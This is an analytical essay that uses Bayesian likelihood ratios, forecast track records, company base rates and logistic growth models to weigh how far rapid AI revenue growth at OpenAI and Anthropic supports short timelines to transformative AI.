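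Someone whose timeline shortened a lot because of revenue may therefore have started out suspecting that AI products were mostly hype. The growth refutes that hypothesis, so they had good reason to update. But someone who expected AI to become a huge industry, and transformative AI to take decades, had already rejected it, so they had less reason to update.

The plateau view can also survive in a modified form, in which sales level off eventually but not necessarily in 2025. Suppose its defenders gave levelling off that year a one-in-three chance, and otherwise expected the same growth as the long-timeline view. The likelihood of 4.6x is then (1/3) × 0.041 + (2/3) × 0.475 ≈ 0.33, and the likelihood ratio favouring the short-timeline view over the plateau view falls from 23 to about 3. Each further year of fast growth would weaken this version too, but slowly. The better evidence against it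 is that customers who can leave at short notice keep buying, at prices well above the cost of serving them.

### What did people predict beforehand?

The example assumed medians of 4x and 2.5x. Real forecasts are a better guide, provided that people made them before they knew the result.

The largest set of forecasts comes from a survey that the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, opened in late 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that most of the 421 respondents had short timelines. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents' median forecast for the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, 4.8 times the $6.4 billion of a year earlier.

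The forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 2.5x from the correct baseline. The organisers gave respondents an older baseline of $4.7 billion, so some may have meant growth of 3.4x. But the older baseline doesn't explain the whole error. Many respondents extrapolated growth of 2x to 3x a year, and even 3x from the correct baseline gives only $19.2 billion. Their intervals were also too narrow. Only 58 percent of the 111 people who gave a valid 80 percent interval for revenue included the right answer, the worst result for any question with such intervals.

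The same people forecast benchmarks much more accurately. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they predicted a top score of 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

This doesn't fit well with the simple idea that people with short timelines foresaw the revenue. A median of 4x is generous to them. We don't know whether respondents with longer timelines forecast lower revenue, because Epoch AI compared the two groups only on benchmarks. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on those, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

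*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027, one of the shortest timelines anyone has set out in detail. In the scenario, the leading company's run rate is $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $55 billion in 2026. Actual revenue has been higher. OpenAI's run rate was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and Anthropic, which has since become the leader, was at $81 billion by the end of October 2026.

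Most of the scenario's other measures fell behind. The AI Futures Project put the overall pace of progress in 2025 at roughly 65 percent of what the scenario had described. AI's contribution to the speed of AI research, which matters most for a timeline of this kind, was also behind schedule. If revenue were a good gauge of how close AI was to automating research, that contribution should not have fallen behind while revenue kept up.

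*Comments on “AI 2027”* called the scenario's 2027 revenue of $140 billion implausible because OpenAI did not expect to earn that much until around 2029. That figure no longer looks implausible. Anthropic would pass it in 2027 if its revenue grew about 1.7x from its October level, though OpenAI would need 2.8x growth from its September level.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, extrapolated revenue growth of 3x a year, which would take AI companies' revenue past hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. It declined to predict when AI would match a skilled person at any cognitive task, because nobody knew which of AI's current weaknesses would remain. It could therefore forecast that revenue would triple every year without committing to a timeline.

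OpenAI's own projections were lower than this trend. In 2024 the company reportedly expected revenue of $100 billion by 2029 (Fortune, 2025). By the autumn of 2025 the projection for 2029 had risen to $145 billion, which *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) uses to test how believable such growth is. Reaching that figure from about $13 billion in 2025 requires growth of only 1.8x a year. Companies have reasons to shade the forecasts they show investors, in either direction, but OpenAI's leaders were not pessimistic about AI. Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic expected growth that year to be slower than the trend. It also saw signs that Anthropic's growth had already slowed from 10x a year to 7x a year since July 2025, but Anthropic then tripled its run rate in a single quarter.

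Exponential View expected a slowdown for a different reason. Data on fast-growing software companies suggest that the growth rate falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles, and in late 2025 the newsletter assumed something similar for OpenAI. The two companies' combined revenue grew 360 percent in 2025, or about 2.2 doublings. Applied crudely to that figure, the rule would have predicted growth of 80 to 150 percent in 2026, or 1.8x to 2.5x.

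People with long timelines gave fewer numbers to check. Narayanan and Kapoor published no revenue forecast. Erdil extrapolated NVIDIA's revenue, and his preferred curve starts at no more than about a doubling a year and then slows. Dwarkesh Patel gave the most usable figure in December 2025, when he said he expected revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Growing from $30 billion to between $200 billion and $900 billion in five years takes an average of 1.5x to 2x a year. In the May 2026 debate that Schubert's essay set off, a sceptic offered to bet that Anthropic's run rate would not reach $125 billion by the end of the year. The sceptic will probably be right, since Reuters' sources expect about $100 billion, but the offer allowed for a great deal of growth.

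| Forecast | When made | Annual growth implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, three companies | from late 2024 | 2.5x to 3.4x in 2025 | 4.8x |
| *AI 2027*, leading company | April 2025 | 3.1x in 2026 | about 4x by October |
| Epoch AI's trend | September 2025 | 3x | 4.6x in 2025, about 5.7x expected in 2026 |
| OpenAI, own revenue | autumn 2025 | 1.8x until 2029 | first nine months of 2026 already 1.7 times all of 2025 |
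| Exponential View's slowdown, applied to both companies | late 2025 | 1.8x to 2.5x in 2026 | about 5.7x expected |
| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | 1.5x to 2x until 2030 | about 5.7x expected in 2026 |

Every forecast in the table was too low or is on course to be. People with short timelines came closer, forecasting around 3x, while people with long timelines forecast 2x or below. With medians of 3x and 2x in the worked example, growth of 4.6x favours the short-timeline view by about 2.8 to 1. That may overstate the difference, because Patel was describing a five-year average and Erdil's curve is steepest at the start. With a long-timeline median of 2.5x, the ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1. With medians of 3x and 2x but a standard deviation of 0.7, which seems fair given how often results fell outside people's intervals, the ratio is 1.7 to 1.

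A likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 3 for the growth of 2025 therefore seems reasonable. It would raise a 20 percent probability of a short timeline to between 27 and 43 percent. That is a meaningful update, but someone who initially thought a short timeline unlikely should still think so.

### How unusual is growth like this?

Mauboussin and Callahan looked for precedents among US public companies from 1950 to 2024. They collected nearly 18,900 five-year periods in which a company began with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars. Average growth was 7 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. OpenAI's projection of $145 billion for 2029 required growth of 108 percent a year from its 2024 revenue, and no company in the sample had managed that. Its projection of $200 billion for 2030 required about 73 percent a year from 2025. No company grew that fast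 in any of the roughly 3,700 periods that began with sales of $10 billion to $15 billion.

A record of zero successes does not make the probability zero. One convention replaces the zero with 3/N, where N is the number of observations, and another with 1/(N + 2). With 18,897 observations, they give about 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 18,900. Morgan Stanley's analysts note in their follow-up that base rates change and that the historical record does not make OpenAI's projections unachievable. So far OpenAI is well ahead of the path it needs to meet them, but the forecast covers five years, so it could still fall behind.

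The choice of companies matters too. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, grew from $1 billion in revenue to $100 billion between 2017 and 2023. ByteDance, which is outside Mauboussin and Callahan's sample, therefore averaged growth of about 115 percent a year for six years, from a smaller starting point. The same growth took Microsoft 28 years, Amazon 18 and Google 14. Anthropic may do it in about two, going from a run rate of $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $100 billion at the end of 2026, although a growing company's run rate reaches each mark earlier than its annual revenue does. Part of this acceleration came before generative AI, and people did not generally take ByteDance's growth as a sign that machines would soon do most human work.

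Google was the standard example of fast growth before AI. Its revenue rose from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005, an average of almost 2.5x a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026). Battelle (2025) reports that growth averaged a little over 70 percent a year over the five years from 2003, when revenue was nearly $1.5 billion. He compared OpenAI's projections with Google's growth in April 2025 to question whether they were realistic.

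A few companies have grown several-fold from a base of more than $1 billion, but none is a close match for AI. Zoom roughly quadrupled its revenue during the COVID-19 pandemic, with sales briefly doubling every quarter. Moderna's revenue multiplied by about 2.5 in one quarter of 2021, from a run rate of $7 billion. Growth at both companies collapsed once the surge in demand had passed, and Moderna's vaccine sales shrank. The pandemic had created that demand, whereas AI companies have mostly attracted customers by improving their products. The two cases therefore show how abruptly growth can end, but they give little evidence about when AI revenue growth will end.

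Nvidia's revenue was still roughly doubling each year after its run rate passed $100 billion. But that growth is part of the same AI boom, so it can't serve as an independent precedent.

OpenAI may be a more useful comparison. It earned about $28 million in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. By the end of 2023 its run rate was above $1 billion, and in 2024 growth slowed to about 3x. You and Bye suggest that coding agents could follow the same pattern, with a jump when the product becomes good enough and slower growth as it spreads. Another jump would then require agents to cross another threshold, such as handling large projects or office work outside programming. Nobody knows how many such thresholds remain or how far apart they are, which is close to the original disagreement about timelines.

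The rarity of this growth is stronger evidence against the idea that AI is ordinary business software than against long timelines. People with long timelines often compare AI to the internet or electricity, so the right comparison for their view is with whole industries. Internet revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s. AI revenue has grown faster than that, which still favours short timelines somewhat, but much less than a record of zero in 18,900 would suggest.

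Mauboussin and Callahan also found that about one company in a thousand grew by 55 to 60 percent a year, where a bell curve would predict practically none. The worked example's curves probably understate the chance of extreme growth too. With the example's original medians, ninefold growth, which Anthropic achieved in 2025, would favour the short-timeline view by 7 to 1. Curves with fatter tails would give a smaller ratio, because when growth is far above what either side expected, the most likely explanation is often something neither had considered.

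### Counting the same evidence twice

Treating one observation as several can make the update much larger. Suppose someone starts with a 20 percent probability of a short timeline and checks AI revenue every quarter of 2025. Each time, they see it growing at a pace of 4.6x a year and apply a likelihood ratio of 2. After four quarters, they have multiplied their odds by 16 and raised their probability to 80 percent. A friend who checked once, in December, and applied the same ratio would be at 33 percent with the same information.

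A quarter's growth is less informative than a year's, so it is a mistake to give them equal weight. Even if the quarters were independent, each would deserve a likelihood ratio of only about 1.19, since four of those multiply to 2.0. In practice, the quarters share many customers, so by the third quarter much of the growth over the previous year is already in place.

A second year of fast growth should shift the odds less than the original curves imply, because people should have revised their expectations after the first. After seeing 4.6x in 2025, a person with a long timeline might have raised their median for 2026 to 3.5x, and a person with a short one might have raised theirs to 5x. Growth of 5.7x in 2026 would then give a ratio of about 1.6. Combined with the ratio of 2.0 for 2025, that would raise the 20 percent to 44 percent. With the original curves, the ratio for 2026 would be about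 3.0, and the two years together would raise the 20 percent to about 60 percent.

Treating revenue and benchmark scores as separate confirmations also overcounts the evidence, because a better model can raise both. Suppose a big improvement in coding ability had a 60 percent chance of happening in a given year under the short-timeline view and a 30 percent chance under the long-timeline view, and that it always led to both a record benchmark score and a jump in sales. Someone who sees the score should double their odds of short timelines. If the jump in sales follows, they should not change those odds again, because they already knew the improvement had happened. Doubling them a second time would raise a starting probability of 20 percent to 50 percent, instead of the correct 33 percent.

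Sales add some information because a better benchmark score doesn't guarantee them. They show that people outside the laboratory found the improvement useful, which a benchmark can't establish. The better the benchmark predicts sales, the less information they add. Someone who believes the AI Futures Project's formula linking revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and knows that models gained 15 points, learns nothing more about capability from tenfold revenue growth. Revenue should interest them only if it departs from the formula's prediction, and then they would have to consider the other influences on sales.

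Kokotajlo's reasoning in August 2026 shows how difficult it is to keep sources of evidence independent. He supplemented the project's three methods, one of which uses revenue, with a comparison of real events to *AI 2027*. That comparison suggested an automated coder in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 percent of the scenario's speed. Revenue is also one of the measures in the comparison, so it influenced his forecast twice. The effect was small, since the comparison moved his date only one month earlier.

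### How did forecasters change their timelines?

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their median dates for AI that matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier.

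Revenue was among their reasons, though not the main one. The first reason they listed was a new version of METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. They regarded these measurements, from an organisation that tests AI systems, as the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding, and the task length was still rising quickly. They also said that agents had progressed faster than expected over the previous three to five months. As evidence of progress outside tests, they cited Anthropic's tenfold growth and its coding agent, Claude Code, which had reached a revenue run rate of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They gave some weight to the pace of events relative to *AI 2027*, and a little to AI company researchers' repeated predictions that research would soon be automated.

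Several of these reasons overlap, because better coding agents would complete longer tasks in METR's tests, increase Claude Code sales and make researchers more confident. The forecasters put most weight on METR's measurements, so they at least avoided counting all three in full.

A reader then asked them what OpenAI and Anthropic would earn by the end of 2026. They replied that the trend lines pointed to $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI, but that they found it hard to imagine Anthropic leading by so much with less computing power. Their doubt was sensible, but the trend lines have been more accurate so far. The latest expectations are about $100 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI.

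Their earlier and later revisions suggest that revenue alone changed their forecasts little. During 2025, AI companies earned about twice what most respondents to the AI Digest survey had expected, but the project's timelines lengthened, while measures such as AI's contribution to research lagged behind the *AI 2027* scenario. By August 2026, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic had more than tripled since January, yet the project's timelines had shortened only slightly.

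## Would continued growth at a much larger scale tell the views apart?

While AI revenue is small, growth of several-fold a year fits both views, because a product with a modest market can sell as fast at first as one that will transform the economy. The difference should appear as revenue approaches the limit of the smaller market. The logistic curve is a standard way to describe growth towards a limit:

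dR/dt = rR(1 − R/K)

R is annual revenue, t is time in years, and r is the rate at which revenue would grow if the market had no limit. K is the revenue ceiling, the level at which revenue would settle if the technology stopped improving and everyone who would gain from it used it. The bracket lowers the growth rate as revenue approaches the ceiling. It equals 0.99 when revenue is 1 percent of the ceiling, so it has almost no effect, but it cuts the growth rate in half when revenue is half the ceiling.

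If revenue starts at R₀, the equation has the solution

R(t) = K / (1 + (K/R₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

The starting value is $150 billion, roughly what the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic should be in late 2026. If revenue would quadruple every year without a ceiling, r = ln 4, so e^(−rt) is 1/4 after one year and 1/16 after two. With a ceiling of $1 trillion, revenue after one year is 1 / (1 + 5.67/4) ≈ $0.41 trillion. The table compares three ceilings.

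| Time | Ceiling of $1 trillion | Ceiling of $10 trillion | Ceiling of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year earlier | $0.042 trillion | $0.038 trillion | $0.038 trillion |
| Start | $0.15 trillion | $0.15 trillion | $0.15 trillion |
| After six months | $0.26 trillion | $0.30 trillion | $0.30 trillion |
| After one year | $0.41 trillion | $0.57 trillion | $0.60 trillion |
| After two years | $0.74 trillion | $1.96 trillion | $2.35 trillion |
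| After three years | $0.92 trillion | $4.94 trillion | $8.77 trillion |

Past revenue growth barely distinguishes these ceilings. Revenue would have grown 3.6x over the previous year with the lowest ceiling and about 4x with the other two, and nobody knows r precisely enough to use that difference. After six months, the first two paths are 13 percent apart, less than the gap that accounting methods can create. After two years, the higher path is more than two and a half times the lower. But even then, a ceiling of $10 trillion is hard to tell from one of $100 trillion, which is close to the size of the world economy.

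Fitting a logistic curve to recent revenue gives an unreliable estimate of the ceiling. Three equally spaced observations are enough to determine the curve. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the first three quarters of 2026 was about $10.4 billion, $18.3 billion and $27 billion, which gives a ceiling of about $165 billion a year and would vindicate the plateau view. But if third-quarter revenue had been $28 billion, the ceiling would be about $200 billion. And if the companies reach the combined run rate of $170 billion that people expect by the end of December, they will pass the $165 billion ceiling within three months of the last observation. The run rates at the start of 2024, 2025 and 2026 give no ceiling, because percentage growth sped up over those two years and on a logistic curve it can only slow down.

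### When growth slows and restarts

Modeling revenue with a single S-curve assumes a fixed product, but AI companies keep releasing better ones. Each major improvement may open a new market with its own ceiling, so total revenue can slow and then speed up again. You and Bye write that growth curves are often "just a series of stacked S-curves". Their two examples are the growth spurts that followed ChatGPT in 2023 and capable coding agents in 2026.

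An invented example shows how misleading the slow phase can be. Existing products earn $150 billion and have a ceiling of $300 billion. A new kind of product earns $10 billion but has a ceiling of $3 trillion. Both follow logistic curves with r = ln 4. The table gives revenue in billions of dollars, rounded.

| Year | Existing products | New products | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 10 | 160 | – |
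| 1 | 240 | 40 | 280 | 1.7x |
| 2 | 282 | 152 | 435 | 1.6x |
| 3 | 295 | 529 | 824 | 1.9x |
| 4 | 299 | 1,384 | 1,683 | 2.0x |

Fitting one logistic curve to the first three totals would give an estimated ceiling of about $880 billion, but two years later revenue would be almost twice that. The early slowdown was real, but it reflected the market for the existing products and was almost no help in predicting revenue from the new ones.

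Both views allow for further steps like this. People with short timelines expect them soon and across most kinds of work, while people with long timelines expect fewer of them or longer gaps between them. Renewed growth is therefore more informative if it comes from a new kind of work. If revenue growth sped up in 2027 because AI had begun to handle insurance claims or run laboratory experiments from start to finish, that would favour short timelines more than an equal acceleration in sales to programmers.

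### Improvement or diffusion?

You and Bye say the outlook for growth depends partly on whether revenue comes from progress in AI or from diffusion, which slows a lot after a few years. If it comes mostly from diffusion, companies will eventually run out of new customers and uses for existing AI. If it comes mostly from progress, growth can last as long as the models keep getting better.

A high share of revenue from new models does not by itself show that model improvement matters most, because existing customers tend to switch to the newest model. Azhar (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are at most six months old, and that new models seem key to spurring growth. But if a firm spends $1 million a year on an old model and then spends the same amount on its successor, all of its spending now goes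 to a new model, although Anthropic earns no more than before.

Anthropic's run rates show that many customers did switch to newer models. The run rate rose from $9 billion to at least $27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and was about $71 billion at the end of September. If Azhar's share applied on that date, models that were already on sale in March earned at most about $14 billion a year, at least $13 billion less than they had in March. Total spending also rose by around $40 billion, which switching can't explain. But to credit that rise to better models, we would need to know how much customers would have spent if Anthropic had released nothing after March. They might have spent much of the $40 billion anyway, as more of their employees learned to use the older models.

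Figures on customers have a similar problem. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September. This measure normally compares what the same customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, so Anthropic's existing customers had increased their spending about ninefold. Its quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold. If the measure covers all customers, customers who were already paying a year earlier account for roughly three-quarters of current revenue.

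Growth therefore came mainly from existing customers and much less from firms buying AI for the first time. That would fit improvement, since better models give customers more reasons to use them. It would also fit diffusion inside firms, as when a company tries a coding agent with 20 programmers and later gives it to 3,000. Ehsan notes that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. Some were new, but many had probably been smaller customers before.

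A long period without a major release from any company would be a better test. If revenue kept growing at the same pace for a year without better models, diffusion would be the likely explanation. A gap at one company would be weaker evidence, because its customers can go to a competitor.

### A high ceiling is not a short timeline

The revenue ceiling is the most a given technology could earn, while a timeline is a forecast of when a much more capable one will arrive. Present-day AI could have a very high ceiling even if AI that can do most human work is still decades away.

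One defender of the tenfold extrapolation conceded that AI not too different from today's might earn $10 trillion a year after spreading for another decade, but not by 2029.

The logistic curve supports this distinction. If AI revenue starts at $150 billion, initially doubles each year and has a fixed ceiling of $10 trillion, it reaches $1.1 trillion after three years and $9.4 trillion after ten, without any improvement in the technology. If it initially quadruples each year, it still reaches only $4.9 trillion after three years. For revenue to reach $10 trillion by the end of 2029, the ceiling would have to be much higher, or sales would have to spread faster.

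The same level of revenue therefore supports different conclusions depending on when it is reached. Growing from $150 billion at the end of 2026 to $10 trillion by the end of 2029 would require revenue to multiply by about 4 each year, which would be very hard to explain without AI that can replace many professionals directly. If revenue reached $10 trillion by the end of 2036 instead, it would need to multiply by only about 1.5 each year. That would be an extraordinary business success, but it is compatible with a long timeline.

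### Which thresholds would be informative?

One common suggestion is to see whether AI companies keep more than doubling their revenue each year after it passes $100 billion. You and Bye's scenario for August 2027 sets a more demanding threshold, combined revenue above $300 billion, which would be almost a tripling in a year. They describe another tripling as "one down, five left to go" on the way to the size of the world economy.

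The table adds two later thresholds and gives a rough probability of reaching each under the short-timeline and long-timeline views. The percentages are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Short-timeline view | Long-timeline view | Likelihood ratio if reached | Likelihood ratio if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $210 billion by August 2027 (2x in a year) | 95% | 85% | 1.1 to 1 for short | 3 to 1 for long |
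| Over $300 billion by August 2027 | 80% | 55% | 1.5 to 1 for short | 2.3 to 1 for long |
| Over $1 trillion by the end of 2028 | 50% | 15% | 3.3 to 1 for short | 1.7 to 1 for long |
| Over $10 trillion by the end of 2029 | 4% | 0.2% | 20 to 1 for short | about 1 to 1 |

Doubling in the year from August 2026 is now a weak test. If the run rate reaches $170 billion by December, it needs to rise only another 24 percent over the next eight months. Most people with long timelines would expect that, so they would learn something only if it didn't happen.

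The $300 billion threshold, which requires revenue to grow about 2.3x a year after December, is a useful test of low ceilings. An earlier rough estimate put the potential revenue of present-day AI at $400 billion. With that ceiling and r = ln 4, revenue would be only about $250 billion by the end of August 2027, even if OpenAI and Anthropic took the whole market. With a ceiling of either $1 trillion or $10 trillion, it would pass $300 billion before then. Reaching the threshold would therefore suggest that the $400 billion estimate was too low, but would not show which of the two higher ceilings is more accurate.

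Revenue of $1 trillion by the end of 2028 would better distinguish the two views. It would exceed the logistic curve's projection for a $1 trillion ceiling and approach $1.2 trillion, the highest of the earlier estimates for present-day AI. Long timelines could still be right, because even Amodei expects existing methods to earn trillions without human-like learning. If the short-timeline view is right, the estimated chance of reaching this revenue is still only 50 percent, because shortages of computing capacity could limit sales or companies could keep their best models for research.

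Reaching the last threshold would be the strongest evidence, but its ratio is also the least certain. If the long-timeline view gave it a probability of 0.1 percent instead of 0.2, the ratio would double, and nobody can judge such small probabilities that precisely. Missing it would be almost no evidence either way, since even most people with short timelines don't expect revenue to get that high. Between the last two thresholds, You and Bye's trend reaches the point where the leading companies' revenue equals the annual growth of today's world economy. They calculate that this would take less than four years at 3x a year. After that, AI sales could keep tripling only if customers severely cut other spending or the whole economy grew much faster.

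The ratios in the table can't be multiplied together, because revenue that passes $1 trillion in 2028 will almost certainly have passed $300 billion in 2027. Once the run rate has passed $300 billion, the probability that it goes on to pass $1 trillion rises to 0.50 / 0.80 ≈ 63 percent under the short-timeline view and 0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 27 percent under the long one. The ratio for this second step is therefore about 2.3, and multiplying it by the 1.5 for the first step gives the 3.3 in the table. Someone who initially gave a short timeline a 20 percent probability and a long one 80 percent would give the short one about 45 percent after revenue passed both thresholds.

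### What would a slowdown mean?

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue followed a single logistic curve, a fall of that size would mean revenue was well on its way to the ceiling, but several other causes contributed to the slowdown.

Lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the two quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by 52 percent. Besides stronger competition, Mowshowitz mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. The run rate rose 14 percent in October, which fits his expectation,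 though one month is weak evidence.

Anthropic also seems to have been short of computing capacity. It used $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. A company whose customers were losing interest would have little reason to pay extra for short-term capacity, unless it wanted it for research.

Anthropic's amended filing revealed weaker growth but did not suggest that its research progress was slowing. In it, the company stated that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, explains that this means AI speeds up progress so much that one year brings as much as two did between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic may want to impress investors before it sells shares, but a warning of this kind also invites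 regulation.

Someone with a short timeline might have given an 80 percent chance that one leading company would slow down like this in 2026, and someone with a long timeline might have given 90 percent. These guesses give a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 to 1 in favour of a long timeline. The ratio is close to 1 because Anthropic's spring growth was exceptional, and OpenAI's growth rose while Anthropic's fell.

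Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's revenue will be about $82 billion in the next year if the slowdown continues, but $193 billion or more at any of the growth rates they measured from the company's filing. They conclude that six quarters of history are not enough to determine which path the company is on. The lower figure already looks too pessimistic, because the run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, so Anthropic could earn $82 billion in 2027 with almost no further growth.

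Anthropic's warning that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply, should be given a likelihood ratio of about 1. Companies that sell shares have strong legal reasons to disclose risks, so Anthropic would probably have included this one whatever its managers believed about AI. Growth is also almost certain to slow eventually, since revenue cannot exceed the size of the economy.

A slowdown caused by a chip shortage is equally weak evidence about the ceiling. Suppose customers would spend $300 billion a year if the long-timeline view is right and $600 billion if the short-timeline view is right, but the companies only have enough chips to earn $200 billion. Revenue is $200 billion in both cases, so it doesn't support one view over the other. A long shortage could still delay transformative AI by limiting research, but forecasters can learn about that more directly from chip production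 and data centre construction.

Credit markets could cause the next shortage of computing capacity. According to 吕, Anthropic warns that some of its partners rely on outside financing to build that capacity. If financing tightens, the capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more. About $214 billion of the company's roughly $895 billion in commitments depends on conditions including partners obtaining financing, finishing facilities and getting regulatory approval. Higher interest rates could therefore slow Anthropic's sales a year or two later without any change in what its models can do.

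Prices help to distinguish a chip shortage from a lack of demand. Chip rental prices rise in a shortage, whereas chips stand idle and companies discount their models when demand is running out. Anthropic's third quarter had some signs of both, since the company paid more for compute while cutting its own prices. That combination fits strong demand for AI and strong competition between the companies selling it.

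A slowdown would favour long timelines more clearly if the leading companies' combined revenue grew less than 1.5x in a year even though chips were easy to rent and several companies had released much better models. With r = ln 4, growth at that pace would mean that revenue had reached about 70 percent of its ceiling and that the new models had not started another growth curve. This outcome might have a 10 percent chance under the short-timeline view, mostly because companies could be keeping their best systems for research, and a 35 percent chance under the long-timeline view. The likelihood ratio would then be 3.5 to 1 in favour of a long timeline, which would lower a 20 percent probability of a short timeline to about 7 percent.

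## Does it matter whether customers pay for automated work or for assistance?

Transformative AI, by definition, can do most of the work people now do. Some AI revenue is already automation revenue, which comes from work that an AI completes without a person working alongside it. The rest is assistance revenue, which comes from tools that help a person who still does the job. A run rate combines the two, but $100 billion of automation revenue would be stronger evidence for a short timeline than $100 billion of subscriptions to a writing assistant.

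### The same revenue from two products

Suppose that two companies each earn $100 billion a year from AI for knowledge workers, whose average salary worldwide is $20,000. One company sells an assistant for $1,000 a year per user. The other finishes whole tasks for half of what a person would cost, so it charges $10,000 for the amount of work that one person does in a year. (The figures are invented, apart from the salary, which follows from Erdil's estimate of wages for remote work.)

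| | Assistance company | Automation company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Current sales | 100 million users | The work of 10 million people |
| Revenue if it reached all 1 billion knowledge workers or did all their work | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
| What it needs to double revenue at the same price | 100 million more users | Another 10 million people's work, possibly from the same customers |

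If the assistant saves each user 10 percent of their time, it also frees the equivalent of 10 million people. The two products may therefore be equally useful today, but they require different abilities from the AI. An assistant can sell well while failing at most of a job, because its user does the rest. A lawyer may pay for a tool that finds relevant precedents but cannot judge which matter. A company that sells finished contract reviews has to get the difficult parts right as well.

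The two kinds of revenue also differ in how far they can grow. Firms usually pay for assistants out of software budgets, which are small compared with wages. According to the investment research firm Sacra, a premium seat on Anthropic's Team plan costs at most $125 a month, or $1,500 a year. Automated work competes for the roughly $20 trillion that Erdil estimates employers pay for remote work. In *Anthropic's IPO*, Lorica (2026) notes that Anthropic points investors to an even larger figure, the more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers generate each year. He cautions that this is not the same as the revenue available to AI companies.

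A company that automates a single occupation has a much lower revenue ceiling than the assistance company, which could sell to everyone. If the world has 30 million programmers who earn $40,000 on average, a company that did all their work with AI for half the price would earn $600 billion a year.

### How to recognise payment for automated work

Anthropic separates its revenue into usage fees and subscriptions, which don't correspond to automation and assistance, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs of how much comes from automation.

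| Sign | Short-timeline view predicts | Long-timeline view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay per task or per token (the word fragments that models read and write) | Usage fees overtake subscriptions in most industries | Usage fees dominate in software, subscriptions elsewhere |
| AI works with nobody present | Agents finish office projects lasting days, and people see only the result | Unattended work stays mostly where software can check the result |
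| Spending per employee approaches a salary | Common in many occupations within a few years | Rare outside programming and AI research |
| Headcount falls while output holds steady | Several occupations shrink within about five years | Declines are slow or limited to a few occupations |

Pricing by the token is the weakest of these signs of automation, because a programmer who asks for one change at a time and reads every line can also pay by the token, and a subscriber can leave an agent running overnight. Falling headcount is the hardest sign to explain without automation, but it appears late because firms tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

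### What Anthropic's customers buy

About four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees and the rest from subscriptions. Sacra points out that an agent makes many calls to a model to read and edit files and run tests, so a customer's spending can grow without a matching rise in users. For one of its newer products, still in beta, Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour that an agent is active, plus the usual token fees. An agent that ran all year would cost about $700 in hourly fees, whether or not anyone was watching it.

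Much of the growth comes from programming. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst of Anthropic's revenue growth. Anthropic released Cowork, a similar agent for other office work, as a preview in January 2026, and reports that people adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same point after its release. But people can adopt a tool without spending much on it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that users of Claude's Enterprise plan who do not code spend an average of less than $75 a month. That is under $900 a year, about what people spend on an AI assistant.

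Spending is also concentrated. The roughly 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September accounted for 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million customers averaged roughly $230. The five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of revenue over the first nine months but only 21 percent in the third quarter, so Anthropic's dependence on them seems to be falling. It is clear from the large accounts that most of the revenue comes from businesses rather than individuals using chatbots, but not how people work, since a large customer may be a software firm that builds Claude into its own product.

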